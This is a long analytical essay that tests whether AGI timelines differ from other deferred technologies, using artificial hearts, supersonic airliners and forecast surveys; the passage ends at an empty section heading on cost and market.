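# Is AGI Different from Artificial Hearts, Supersonic Airliners and Mars Missions? Testing the Claimed Differences

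## What the comparison claims and how to test a difference

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they can, though the exact threshold varies by author. Researchers have forecast its arrival since the early decades of the field, and the first dates passed without it. A permanent artificial heart, a new supersonic airliner and a crewed landing on Mars have similar histories. Each is a deferred goal, meaning that someone set a date for it and moved the date back as it approached.

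Sceptics about AGI base their expectations on earlier technological goals that were deferred. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, had encountered the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that people should adjust their expectations to match. The broader argument is that AGI resembles other technologies that were always some years away, and because those were delayed, AGI will be too. This is reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. The usual way to resist it is to find a disanalogy, a difference between two cases that weakens the inference from one to the other.

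### The record of missed forecasts

The comparison has force because AI researchers have been badly wrong before. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects some of the best-known examples. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A year later Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory, expected a laboratory to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, soon predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. In the 1970s, after very negative official reviews, the British and American governments cut their funding, and the field entered its first "AI winter". Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s and ended the same way by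 the end of the decade.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and they could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. If people choose about twenty years whenever anyone asks, the number carries little information about AI. The similarity between experts and non-experts did not hold up in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, which used an edited version of the same data in which the two groups' forecasts look fairly different. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remained in most groups, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

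The record of AI forecasts may be weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows one burst of very bad forecasts about general intelligence followed by a long period of caution, rather than sixty years of continuous error. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by Coefficient Giving, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that later writers commonly exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the earlier failure. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

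The choice of comparison cases matters as well. Anyone who draws up a list of deferred goals by looking for things that are late will get a list on which everything is late. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who thinks people have overestimated AI "again and again", points out that the Global Positioning System also disappointed its sponsors for years, came close to cancellation more than once, and then spread into uses its designers had never considered. Doug Muir (2025), in *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)*, writes off crewed Mars missions and commercial fusion before 2050, but recalls that people in 1940 could promise commercial atomic power within twenty years, and got it. (AGI is not among the things Muir rules out.)

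Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have recently moved earlier, which is awkward for the sceptic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median AI researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. The community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a less demanding definition than most. However, FutureSearch tracked two well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* found that most forecasts covering the previous eighteen months had been too slow. A predicted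 date can move closer for years and still be missed, but the evidence no longer fits the simple version of the comparison, in which AGI always stays twenty years away.

### Four differences and a reply

People who expect AGI to escape the pattern usually begin by pointing out that it is software. A programmer can change a program and run it again the same day, whereas an engineer improving a mechanical heart has to build a new one and test it in a body. The iteration cycle, the time from one design through testing to an improved design, can therefore be far shorter for software. Finished software also spreads quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

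A related claim is that AGI faces no approval gate, which is a legal requirement to get permission or a certificate before anyone may use a product. An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, but a company can release a new chatbot when it likes.

Another difference is that AI developers can show measured progress, while the backers of a Mars mission have no comparable record. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the scores have risen steadily.

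Finally, defenders of early dates say that no single physical barrier stands in the way of AGI. Engineers can't change the distance to Mars, and Muir compares three days' travel to the Moon with roughly two years for a Mars round trip. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity that rules out AGI or sets a minimum wait for it.

Sceptics reply that the decisive problems may be ones nobody can see yet. They point to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. A system can handle the common cases early, look nearly finished, and then need many more years for the rest. The usual example is the self-driving cars that several companies promised for 2020. Mitchell describes an older example, the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which ran on rules written by human specialists. They proved brittle in new situations because the specialists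 had been relying on unstated common sense. Developers could not have found that gap by counting the rules already written.

Mitchell also revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection to what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any improvement in a program is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The objection applies to benchmarks because a rising score is evidence about AGI only if getting better at the benchmark's tasks leads towards AGI, and the rise alone doesn't establish that.

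Early AI is a problem for anyone who relies on the four differences. Simon's machines also ran on software, needed no certificate and broke no known law of physics, yet his forecast was wrong by decades. Hardware may be part of the explanation. Mitchell dates deep neural networks, the basis of present-day AI, to the 1970s, but they couldn't do much until huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods were available. So AI, though it was software, still depended on machines that other people had yet to build. Steady measured progress over a wide range of tasks is more plausibly new.

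A person can accept much of the sceptics' reply and still expect AGI soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their productivity, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. He and the sceptics agree that the gap exists but disagree about how long it will take to close.

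### Testing a difference

It is easy to list differences between any two technologies. Hearts are wet and airliners are loud. To find out whether a difference gives any reason to expect AGI sooner, one can put three questions to it:

1. Does the difference hold?
2. Did the feature that AGI lacks cause the delay in the old case?
3. Does AGI have another obstacle that would do the same work?

A claimed difference between AGI and an older goal takes the older case out of the sceptic's evidence only if the difference is real, the feature AGI lacks did delay the older goal, and AGI has no obstacle of its own that would take as long to overcome. If AGI does have such an obstacle, the older case can still be a fair guide to the length of the wait, even though the cause is different.

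A difference will often explain only part of a delay. If certification accounted for three years of a twenty-year delay, an AGI developer who needs no certificate would avoid those three years, but the other seventeen would still need an explanation.

Airships, which are also on Muir's list, have flown since the nineteenth century, and enthusiasts have announced their return many times. An argument that they are no guide to AGI because an aircraft needs a certificate and an AI model does not would fail on the question of cause. The difference is largely true, but Muir blames the airships' other problems. They are fragile, need a lot of labour and ground equipment, and cope badly with weather; above all, they are much slower than aeroplanes and much more expensive than trains or trucks. Even if regulators waived every certificate, a company with freight to move would still hire a truck.

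An argument from cost does better. Running costs did keep airships out of use, on Muir's account, and software is cheap to copy. The trouble comes with the third question, since copying a model is cheap but running it takes chips and electricity, and a machine that could do a lawyer's work at twenty times a lawyer's fee would be in much the same position as the airship. Some forecasters take this seriously enough to write it into their definitions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as AGI only if running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Whether high running costs will in fact hold AGI back is an open empirical matter. (Muir's list is a short blog post and no history of the airship industry, so the example shows how the test works and proves little about airships.)

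Substitute obstacles are the hardest part of the test because people tend to name the ones they can see, and those go out of date. In 2017 Brooks offered as evidence the claim that no program could understand a single page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. In 2025 Patel, who studied computer science at university, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models had become better coders than he was. Other obstacles may remain, but this example shows why a sceptic should say which obstacle they expect to hold back AGI and how anyone could tell if it had been overcome.

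### Arrival and deployment

Airships also show that a technology can exist for more than a century without coming into wide use. Arrival is the date when a capability first exists, and deployment is its wide use. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people build it into widely used products and workflows; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. AI researchers tend to forecast the first stage, while economists tend to forecast the last. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on employment before 2045 may therefore both be right.

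An approval gate normally comes between arrival and deployment. A government that forbids hospitals to use a diagnostic system delays its use, but the system still exists. Sarma and colleagues make this point about AGI, which a company might possess for some time before legal, regulatory or strategic constraints allow wide access. A gate can also delay arrival itself in two ways. Developers may need permission to run the tests that show whether a system works, as they do when the test involves a human patient. Or they may depend on income from sales to pay for the next round of research.

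The distinction also weakens the optimists' case. If AGI faces no approval gate, that is a reason to expect quick deployment, but little reason to expect anyone to work out how to build it soon. The economic effects would not be immediate either. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

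### What forecasters now expect

A date for AGI means little without a definition, because authors set different thresholds for it. Three recent forecasts show how widely both the dates and the definitions can vary. The first comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The second comes from an interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his estimate and explains what he means by the term. The third comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in a discussion with Kokotajlo published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

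| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, published June 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, within the cost limit | Median expert 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it happens before 2100 |
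| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": an artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

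Legg's bar for minimal AGI is much lower. The Decoder reports that he expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind, which would put it in the early 2030s. Legg is also one of the few forecasters whose predicted date has already arrived. Mitchell records that in 2008 he expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. By the minimal definition, that forecast has slipped by perhaps two or three years in eighteen, far less than Simon's, although the bar may have been lowered since 2008.

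On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected full automation of remote work, meaning "literally everything" that people can do remotely, to take about thirty years. Erdil's later median of 2040 roughly halves that wait, if the two forecasts' targets are close enough to compare.

Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines better than people at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". They list this 69-year gap among the effects of wording, so it shouldn't be read as the time deployment would take. People who share a definition also disagree. Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously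 with a fixed stock of chips. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, even though his definition requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

The definitions also determine how an approval gate could affect each forecast date. Suppose governments everywhere banned the sale of AGI-level systems for five years from the day a laboratory first built one. Legg's date would not change, because an agent in a laboratory satisfies his definition. The milestone forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could not be reached until the ban ended, because its definition requires a product people can buy. Erdil's date would depend on whether full automation means that machines could do all the work or that they are doing it.

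## The total artificial heart: slow testing and medical approval

A total artificial heart replaces both of the heart's pumping chambers, which send blood to the lungs and to the rest of the body. Surgeons have used these devices for decades to keep dying patients alive until a donor heart arrives. Nobody has yet shown that a patient can keep one permanently, although the need is large. Bagley (2026), in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*, reports that heart failure kills more than 450,000 Americans a year, while there were roughly 4,500 heart transplants in 2024. Much of Bagley's account comes from William Cohn, a Houston surgeon and chief medical officer of BiVACOR, which has an artificial heart in trials.

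In April 1969 another Houston surgeon, Denton Cooley, gave a 46-year-old man the first artificial heart used in a human. In earlier animal experiments, the longest survivor had lived about 24 hours. The device ran on compressed air from a bedside console and kept the man's blood moving for 64 hours, but it destroyed red blood cells so quickly that his kidneys failed, and he died 32 hours after an emergency transplant. The air-driven hearts of the 1980s lasted long enough to carry many patients to a transplant, but they still imitated a natural heartbeat, with membranes that flexed and valves that opened and closed. Meanwhile, engineers who built pumps to assist one side of a failing heart switched to continuously spinning rotors, and some patients have lived for more than a decade on a single pump with this design.

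### What a permanent heart has to survive

Blood tends to clot on artificial surfaces and where it stands still, and a clot that breaks loose can cause a stroke. Alain Carpentier, the French surgeon who later designed the Aeson heart, was making valves from animal tissue in the late 1960s to avoid clots, according to RTL's *122 patients ont été implantés* (2026). Doctors can also give anti-clotting drugs, but these make bleeding more likely. Two Australians with BiVACOR hearts died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review concluded that the device was not at fault and pointed to how blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs were managed. But a patient who keeps an artificial heart for years faces the risk of bleeding that whole time.

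Infection enters where a line passes through the skin. The SynCardia heart, the most widely used model, has two air hoses running through the chest wall. An electric heart needs no hoses, but it needs power. BiVACOR's pump uses about one watt for every litre of blood it moves per minute. A resting adult needs about five litres a minute, so the pump would draw about five watts, or 120 watt-hours a day, which is more than a typical laptop battery holds. The battery therefore stays outside the body, connected to the pump by a cable. Engineers hope to send the power through intact skin between two magnetic coils, which is more feasible than with older hearts because the pump uses less power. The device also has to fit inside the chest. BiVACOR says its pump suits most men and women, down to a body surface area of 1.4 square metres.

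An artificial heart must also withstand wear, because every beat bends its membranes and slams its valves, and the patient has no second heart if one of these parts breaks. At 70 beats a minute, it beats about 100,000 times a day, or some 36 million times a year. A company that wants to promise five years of service must therefore show that its device can survive about 180 million beats. Bagley assumes a faster rate of 100 beats a minute, or 144,000 a day, which comes to more than 260 million in five years.

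Engineers can speed up part of this test. A rig that runs at ten times the natural rate completes five years of beats in six months, and a membrane that fails after a certain number of bends will also fail on the rig. Damage that depends on elapsed time, such as a slow chemical change in a plastic that sits in warm blood, is harder to speed up.

BiVACOR tries to avoid the problem. Its pump has one moving part, a rotor suspended by magnets so that it touches nothing. Cohn sees "no reason it shouldn't last indefinitely", but so far that prediction is based on the design. Cardiovascular News' *First phase of BiVACOR early feasibility study completed* reports that the first five American patients had the device for up to a month each, so their combined use was at most about five months. The spinning assist pumps are better evidence that a rotor can last for years, though they do only half the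 work of a total artificial heart.

Some failures appear only in a living body. BiVACOR's engineers 3D-printed dozens of pump shapes and tested each one on the bench, where real blood often behaved in ways their computer models had not predicted. Over about eight and a half years, before BiVACOR's design reached Houston, Cohn and his colleagues replaced the hearts of 68 large animals with pairs of spinning pumps, and only 30 of the animals lived for more than a week. Many specialists had expected trouble balancing the flow between the two sides, but this proved manageable because a spinning pump moves more blood when more blood reaches it. The worst trouble came from small clots that form routinely in the veins of mammals and do no noticeable harm. They drifted into the right-hand pump, lodged in its narrow gaps and stopped it. Faster bench testing would not have revealed this problem, because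 a bench rig has no veins to produce the clots.

### From the bench to approval

An American developer first tests the device on the bench and in animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it in a few people. If larger trials then go well, the company applies for premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which it reserves for devices whose failure could seriously injure or kill. The FDA's rules allow 180 days for that review, not counting any pauses while the company answers questions, and collecting the evidence takes much longer.

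BiVACOR is near the start of this route. After about 40 successful animal implants, regulators required five animals in a row to survive for 30 days. The FDA allowed a first human trial in November 2023, and surgeons from the Texas Heart Institute in Houston operated on the first patient on 9 July 2024, as Clinical Trials Arena's *First patient successfully implanted with BiVACOR’s artificial heart* reports. A donor heart replaced the device eight days later (Texas Heart Institute, 2024). Four more patients received the device by November, and BiVACOR says all five went on to receive a transplant. The FDA then let the company add 15 patients. According to BiVACOR's *News Releases*, a man in Sydney who received the device on 22 November 2024 lived with it for more than 100 days and was able to leave hospital.

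The FDA approved SynCardia's heart in 2004, after a ten-year study in which 79% of the patients who received it survived to a transplant, against 46% of a control group. The approval covers temporary use by patients waiting for a donor heart. SynCardia's parent company, Picard Medical (2026), counts more than 2,100 implants in 27 countries and is developing a fully implantable successor, Emperor, which it hopes to start testing in people in 2028. Picard Medical explained in July 2026 that Emperor replaces the air-driven machinery with an electric drive but keeps the old membranes and valves, which the company presents as a way to build on decades of clinical experience. The electric drive removes the need for air hoses, but the membranes and valves still wear out. BiVACOR has dealt with wear, though its heart still needs a cable through the skin.

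Carmat, the French maker of Aeson, has faced the most interruptions. Its main European trial enrolled 55 patients between December 2022 and May 2025, or about two a month. Carmat's *EFICAS Study Results Confirm the Clinical Performance* (2026) reports that 40 of them (72.7%) met the trial's main goal, against a benchmark of 38% from past data. A historical benchmark is weaker evidence than a control group treated at the same time, and the trial followed patients for only six months after surgery. In the United States, Carmat planned a study of ten patients and completed the first three in 2021.

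| Device | How it pumps | People who have received it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynCardia | Compressed air moves flexible membranes | More than 2,100, including earlier versions | On sale in the United States as a bridge to transplant; successor not yet tested in people |
| Aeson | Imitates the heartbeat and regulates itself | 122, in about 12 countries | Certified in Europe as a bridge to transplant; not approved in the United States |
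| BiVACOR | One magnetically suspended rotor | At least eight, in the United States and Australia | In early trials, with permission for 20 American patients |

The figure for Aeson comes from Euronews' *French heart surgeon Alain Carpentier, creator of Carmat artificial heart* (2026), published the day after Carpentier died at 93. The Texas Heart Institute's *BiVACOR TAH Keeps Australian Man Alive for 100 Days* quotes a prediction by Chris Hayward, who oversaw the Sydney patient's recovery, that "within the next decade" artificial hearts will become the alternative for people who cannot get a donor heart.

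### Heart designs and model releases

Changing an artificial heart that is already in use can take months, as Carmat's Aeson shows. Carmat had stopped all implants by March 2022. DAIC (2022), a cardiology trade magazine, reported that suppliers and the factory could not deliver new devices before October, and that regulators also had to authorise a restart. The European certifier approved the changes on 25 October, and Cardiac Interventions Today's *Carmat Resumes Commercial Implantations of Aeson Artificial Heart in Europe* (2022) reported in late November that implants had resumed.

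The American study moved even more slowly. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Artificial Heart Receives FDA Conditional Approval for Second Cohort of EFS Study*, Carmat altered the device after its first three patients and submitted the changes to the FDA. The FDA cleared the study to proceed to its next group of patients in April 2025, more than three years after the first group had finished. By then European surgeons were using a newer version, which Carmat still had to submit to the FDA.

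In the ten years to the end of 2026, these three companies had three basic designs in patients, and only BiVACOR's was new. (Surgeons first implanted Aeson in 2013, and SynCardia's heart derives from a 1980s design.) Counting each substantial revision as a separate design might raise the total to about six. In 2025 alone, three AI companies released twelve leading models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. At that rate they would release 120 in a decade, which is about 20 times the number of heart designs with revisions included and 120 times the number of new ones.

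The ratio is rough and probably overstates AI's advantage. Several of those models were refinements of one another, and GPT-5.1 was a much smaller change from earlier models than a heart without a beat was from earlier hearts. The companies also tried many designs that they never released, but so did BiVACOR with its printed pumps. A heart engineer can work at something like a programmer's pace on the bench, but falls far behind when a test needs a living body. BiVACOR took about four months to implant its device in five people, whereas a new chatbot can have millions of users within days, and their complaints can shape the next version.

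This is good evidence that it matters whether a technology is software. AI developers can correct a mistake within months by releasing a new model. Cohn's team performed about eight animal operations a year, and each could reveal a fault that required redesigning the pump. A heart surgeon may see only a few new designs reach patients in a career.

### How much of the delay approval caused

The slow testing cycle includes both the time a fault takes to appear in the body and the time a regulator takes to give permission. The comparison with AI needs to separate these delays, because AGI's freedom from regulatory permission matters only if the need for permission was holding artificial hearts back.

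There is a case that slow testing and approval held back the total artificial heart. Carmat's American study paused for more than three years between groups of patients, and an FDA review took up part of that time. Trial rules can also prevent a developer from learning how long a permanent heart lasts, which is the most important fact about it. BiVACOR's American patients had to stay in intensive care, and their doctors quickly put them back on the transplant list, so none kept the device for long. The Sydney patient was under no such restriction and provided over three months of evidence. A developer who could implant hearts freely in people with no prospect of a transplant would find out sooner whether the hearts last.

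But surgeons once had that freedom. Congress did not give the FDA power to require approval of medical devices before sale until 1976, seven years after Cooley's operation. An approval requirement would have stopped the operation, but even without one, the device failed within three days because it destroyed the patient's blood.

Developers who already had permission have often been unable to use it. The FDA agreed in late 2024 to let BiVACOR treat 15 more Americans, yet in March 2026 Bagley wrote that those patients would receive their devices "in the months ahead". Bagley does not explain the wait, but the reason cannot have been the lack of that permission. A starker example is Carmat, which filed for insolvency on 30 June 2025 and then won a certificate under Europe's stricter new device rules, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Artificial heart developer gains key approval as money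 troubles continue*. In August 2025 Carmat was still suspending every new implant, commercial or trial. According to the company, a court approved its sale that December to a new company controlled by Carmat's chairman.

SynCardia's artificial heart has had American approval for 22 years. In the first quarter of 2026, SynCardia's parent company had revenue of $1.2 million and a net loss of $7.6 million, and in May the stock exchange warned the company that its finances no longer met the listing rules. Its finances are weak partly because the device is a bridge to transplant. The device affects which patients live long enough to receive a donor heart but does not increase the number of donor hearts, so the market stays small however many approvals the maker has. A heart that lasted twenty years would have a far larger market.

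The assist pumps are the most useful comparison, because they faced the same American regulator. Once engineers had replaced beating membranes with spinning rotors, the pumps lasted for years and tens of thousands of people received them. If the FDA had been the main obstacle to mechanical circulation, it should have held those back too. (They had an easier task, since they leave the patient's own heart in place and support only one side of it.)

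Approval therefore seems to have added years to particular projects, while clotting, infection and wear account for most of the decades. Even if the FDA caused the whole gap in Carmat's American study, that would be less than four of the 57 years since Cooley's operation. The cost of trials adds further delay, because companies can run out of money while they collect evidence. The French state contributed €13 million towards 52 implants in Aeson's European trial, or €250,000 each. Much of the expense of trials would remain without a regulator, because hospitals and insurers would still ask for proof. Carmat (2025) wanted the European results partly to persuade doctors and to secure reimbursement in France.

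The lack of a general need for regulatory approval is therefore a weak reason to treat AGI differently from the artificial heart, and some AI, including software that diagnoses disease, does need approval. AI's short iteration cycle is a much stronger reason. Slow tests in living bodies caused a large part of the artificial heart's delay, because designers had to wait for clots in the right-hand pump or bleeding in the skull to occur before they could learn about them.

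Whether AGI faces a similar obstacle depends on what kinds of failures remain undiscovered. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and collect years of experience in an afternoon, which is a good way to find rare faults but a poor way to find faults that build up over time. Sixty patients who each have a new heart for one month provide five years of use in total, but they cannot show what happens to one patient in the fifth year. Similarly, testing a thousand AI agents for an hour each may reveal little about whether one agent can manage a project for six months, remember what it learned in the first week and notice that its original plan was wrong. An agent that works faster than people can shorten that test, except where it has to wait for customers, colleagues or experiments. If the abilities AI still lacks can be tested only through such long projects, developers will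 have to wait for some of their results, as heart surgeons did.

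## Supersonic airliners: certification, noise law and running costs

Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried any since. Unlike the developers of the permanent artificial heart, Concorde's engineers met their goal. British and French companies built the aircraft, and regulators certified it. The expected date for a successor that airlines will buy in useful numbers keeps moving back.

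Few airlines wanted Concorde. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, took 14 aircraft between them. Development cost the British and French governments more than £1 billion, several times their first estimate, and sales never recovered the money.

### Drag, fuel and the boom

Pressure disturbances travel through air at the speed of sound. An ordinary airliner flies slower than that, so the air ahead starts to move aside before the wing reaches it. A supersonic aircraft flies faster than the disturbances, so the air has to change direction abruptly, in shock waves. The engines must supply the energy lost to these waves, which the aircraft experiences as an extra backward force called wave drag.

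The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight the wings hold up divided by the drag the engines must overcome. Early Boeing 747s had a ratio of about 17 when cruising at Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound). Concorde's was about 7 at Mach 2, so it needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne of aircraft.

Speed makes up for part of the loss, because a fast aircraft covers more ground in each hour of burning fuel. Engineers combine these effects in the Breguet range equation:

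range = (speed ÷ fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(initial weight ÷ final weight)

Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a 747, but it had only about 0.4 times the lift-to-drag ratio, and its engines burned about twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust. It therefore flew roughly half as far on the same proportion of its weight in fuel (2.4 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.48). It also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at take-off, against about 0.9 for the 747. Together, these differences mean that Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with airline experience, in which a Concorde with 100 seats burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 with nearly 400.

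Concorde's design also left little margin for error. Fuel made up about half of its 185 tonnes at take-off, while a full load of passengers and bags weighed about 10 tonnes. If the aircraft had needed a tenth more fuel, the extra fuel would have weighed nearly as much as the passengers and their bags.

Flying a little slower than Mach 2 improves aerodynamic efficiency only slightly. By a rule of thumb from Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose work shaped Concorde's wing, the best achievable lift-to-drag ratio at Mach number M is 4(M + 3) ÷ M. That gives about 18 at Mach 0.85, 10 at Mach 2 and 11 at Mach 1.7, the speed that the American company Boom Supersonic has chosen for its planned airliner, Overture. Better engines and lighter materials would help Overture, but they have also helped the subsonic aircraft it must compete with.

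Shock waves also cause trouble on the ground. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the shocks from different parts of an aircraft tend to merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. Concorde's sonic boom raised the air pressure by about two pounds per square foot, only a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the jump took a few milliseconds and people heard it as a bang like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, over a strip some 50 miles wide.

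### The ban on overland flight

In 1964 the American government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the booms. Public anger at such tests led the FAA to prohibit civil aircraft in 1973 from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. The FAA reasoned that researchers had not found an acceptable level of boom and that nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce one. The rule therefore limits speed, so it would apply even to a silent supersonic aircraft.

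In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months late, and took comments until 17 August. A bill that would also require repeal passed the House of Representatives in March and a Senate committee in July.

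Under the proposal, an airline could fly supersonically over land if it showed that the boom at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA expects the first operators to meet that limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a descending shock wave bends upwards and can turn back before it reaches the ground.

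Mach cutoff works only while the aircraft moves more slowly than the speed of sound near the ground. In a standard atmosphere without wind, sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 at cruising height, so the limit is 340 ÷ 295, or Mach 1.15. Wind and temperature change this limit. Cruising the 4,000 kilometres from New York to Los Angeles takes about 4.4 hours at Mach 0.85 and 3.3 hours at Mach 1.15. An aircraft built for Mach 1.7 but held to Mach 1.15 over land would therefore save passengers a little over an hour on this route.

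### How an airliner gets its certificate

Permission to fly fast is separate from the type certificate, which every new airliner needs whatever its speed. In the United States a manufacturer gets one as follows:

1. The company applies to the FAA for approval of a design. For a large airliner it normally has five years to finish the process.
2. The two sides settle which safety and noise rules apply. The FAA writes special conditions for features that the existing rules did not foresee.
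3. They agree how the company will prove that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test.
4. The company builds test aircraft and carries out the programme. Engineers load the structure to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and pilots fly hundreds of hours, with a longer minimum if the engine is of a new type.
5. The FAA checks the results and issues the certificate. The factory and each aircraft that leaves it need approvals of their own, and so does any later change to the design.

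The engine goes through a similar process for its own certificate. Step 2 is more complicated for a supersonic airliner, because the FAA must set noise standards before it can certify any aircraft, and it has not finished the take-off and landing standards for supersonic ones. It proposed standards in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994, then proposed new ones in 2020 but turned to negotiating an international standard. Because the standards are unfinished, the FAA does not expect its 2026 proposal alone to lead to any applications for a type certificate. A manufacturer that applied before they are finished could still get a certificate, since the law requires the FAA to write standards for that particular aircraft.

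### Three aircraft in late 2026

Boom's XB-1, a single-seat test aircraft, is the only one of the three that has finished its work. Boom planned to fly it in 2017 but first flew it in 2024. It broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff on 10 February, under one of only four special authorisations the FAA has issued.

NASA's X-59 addresses the harder problem of flying at full speed with a boom that people can tolerate. Its long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging. The 2018 contract called for delivery by the end of 2021, but the aircraft first flew in October 2025. It first flew supersonically in June 2026, at about Mach 1.1 (Rommen, 2026, *NASA aircraft breaks sound barrier in first supersonic test flight*). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (Comoglio, 2026, *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing*). NASA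 took ownership on 18 November.

These flights have revealed little about what people on the ground will hear. GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) reports that when the X-59 first reached its target of Mach 1.4, an F-15 flying alongside masked the sound with its own boom. NASA still has to measure the noise over a test range, then fly over several communities and survey the residents. The international aviation body setting a standard for quieter booms does not expect to finish it before 2031. The FAA's proposal would ban booms over land that exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot.

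Boom's Overture exists only as a design and some engine parts. Boom once hoped to have it in service in 2023 and later moved the date to 2029. United Airlines has a conditional order for 15, but its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026, "It's not going to happen in '29. It's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). In November Boom ran a prototype of the engine's core for the first time. The same core will drive gas turbines that Boom intends to sell to AI data centres, and the turbines will come first (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026).

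### Cost, market and permission

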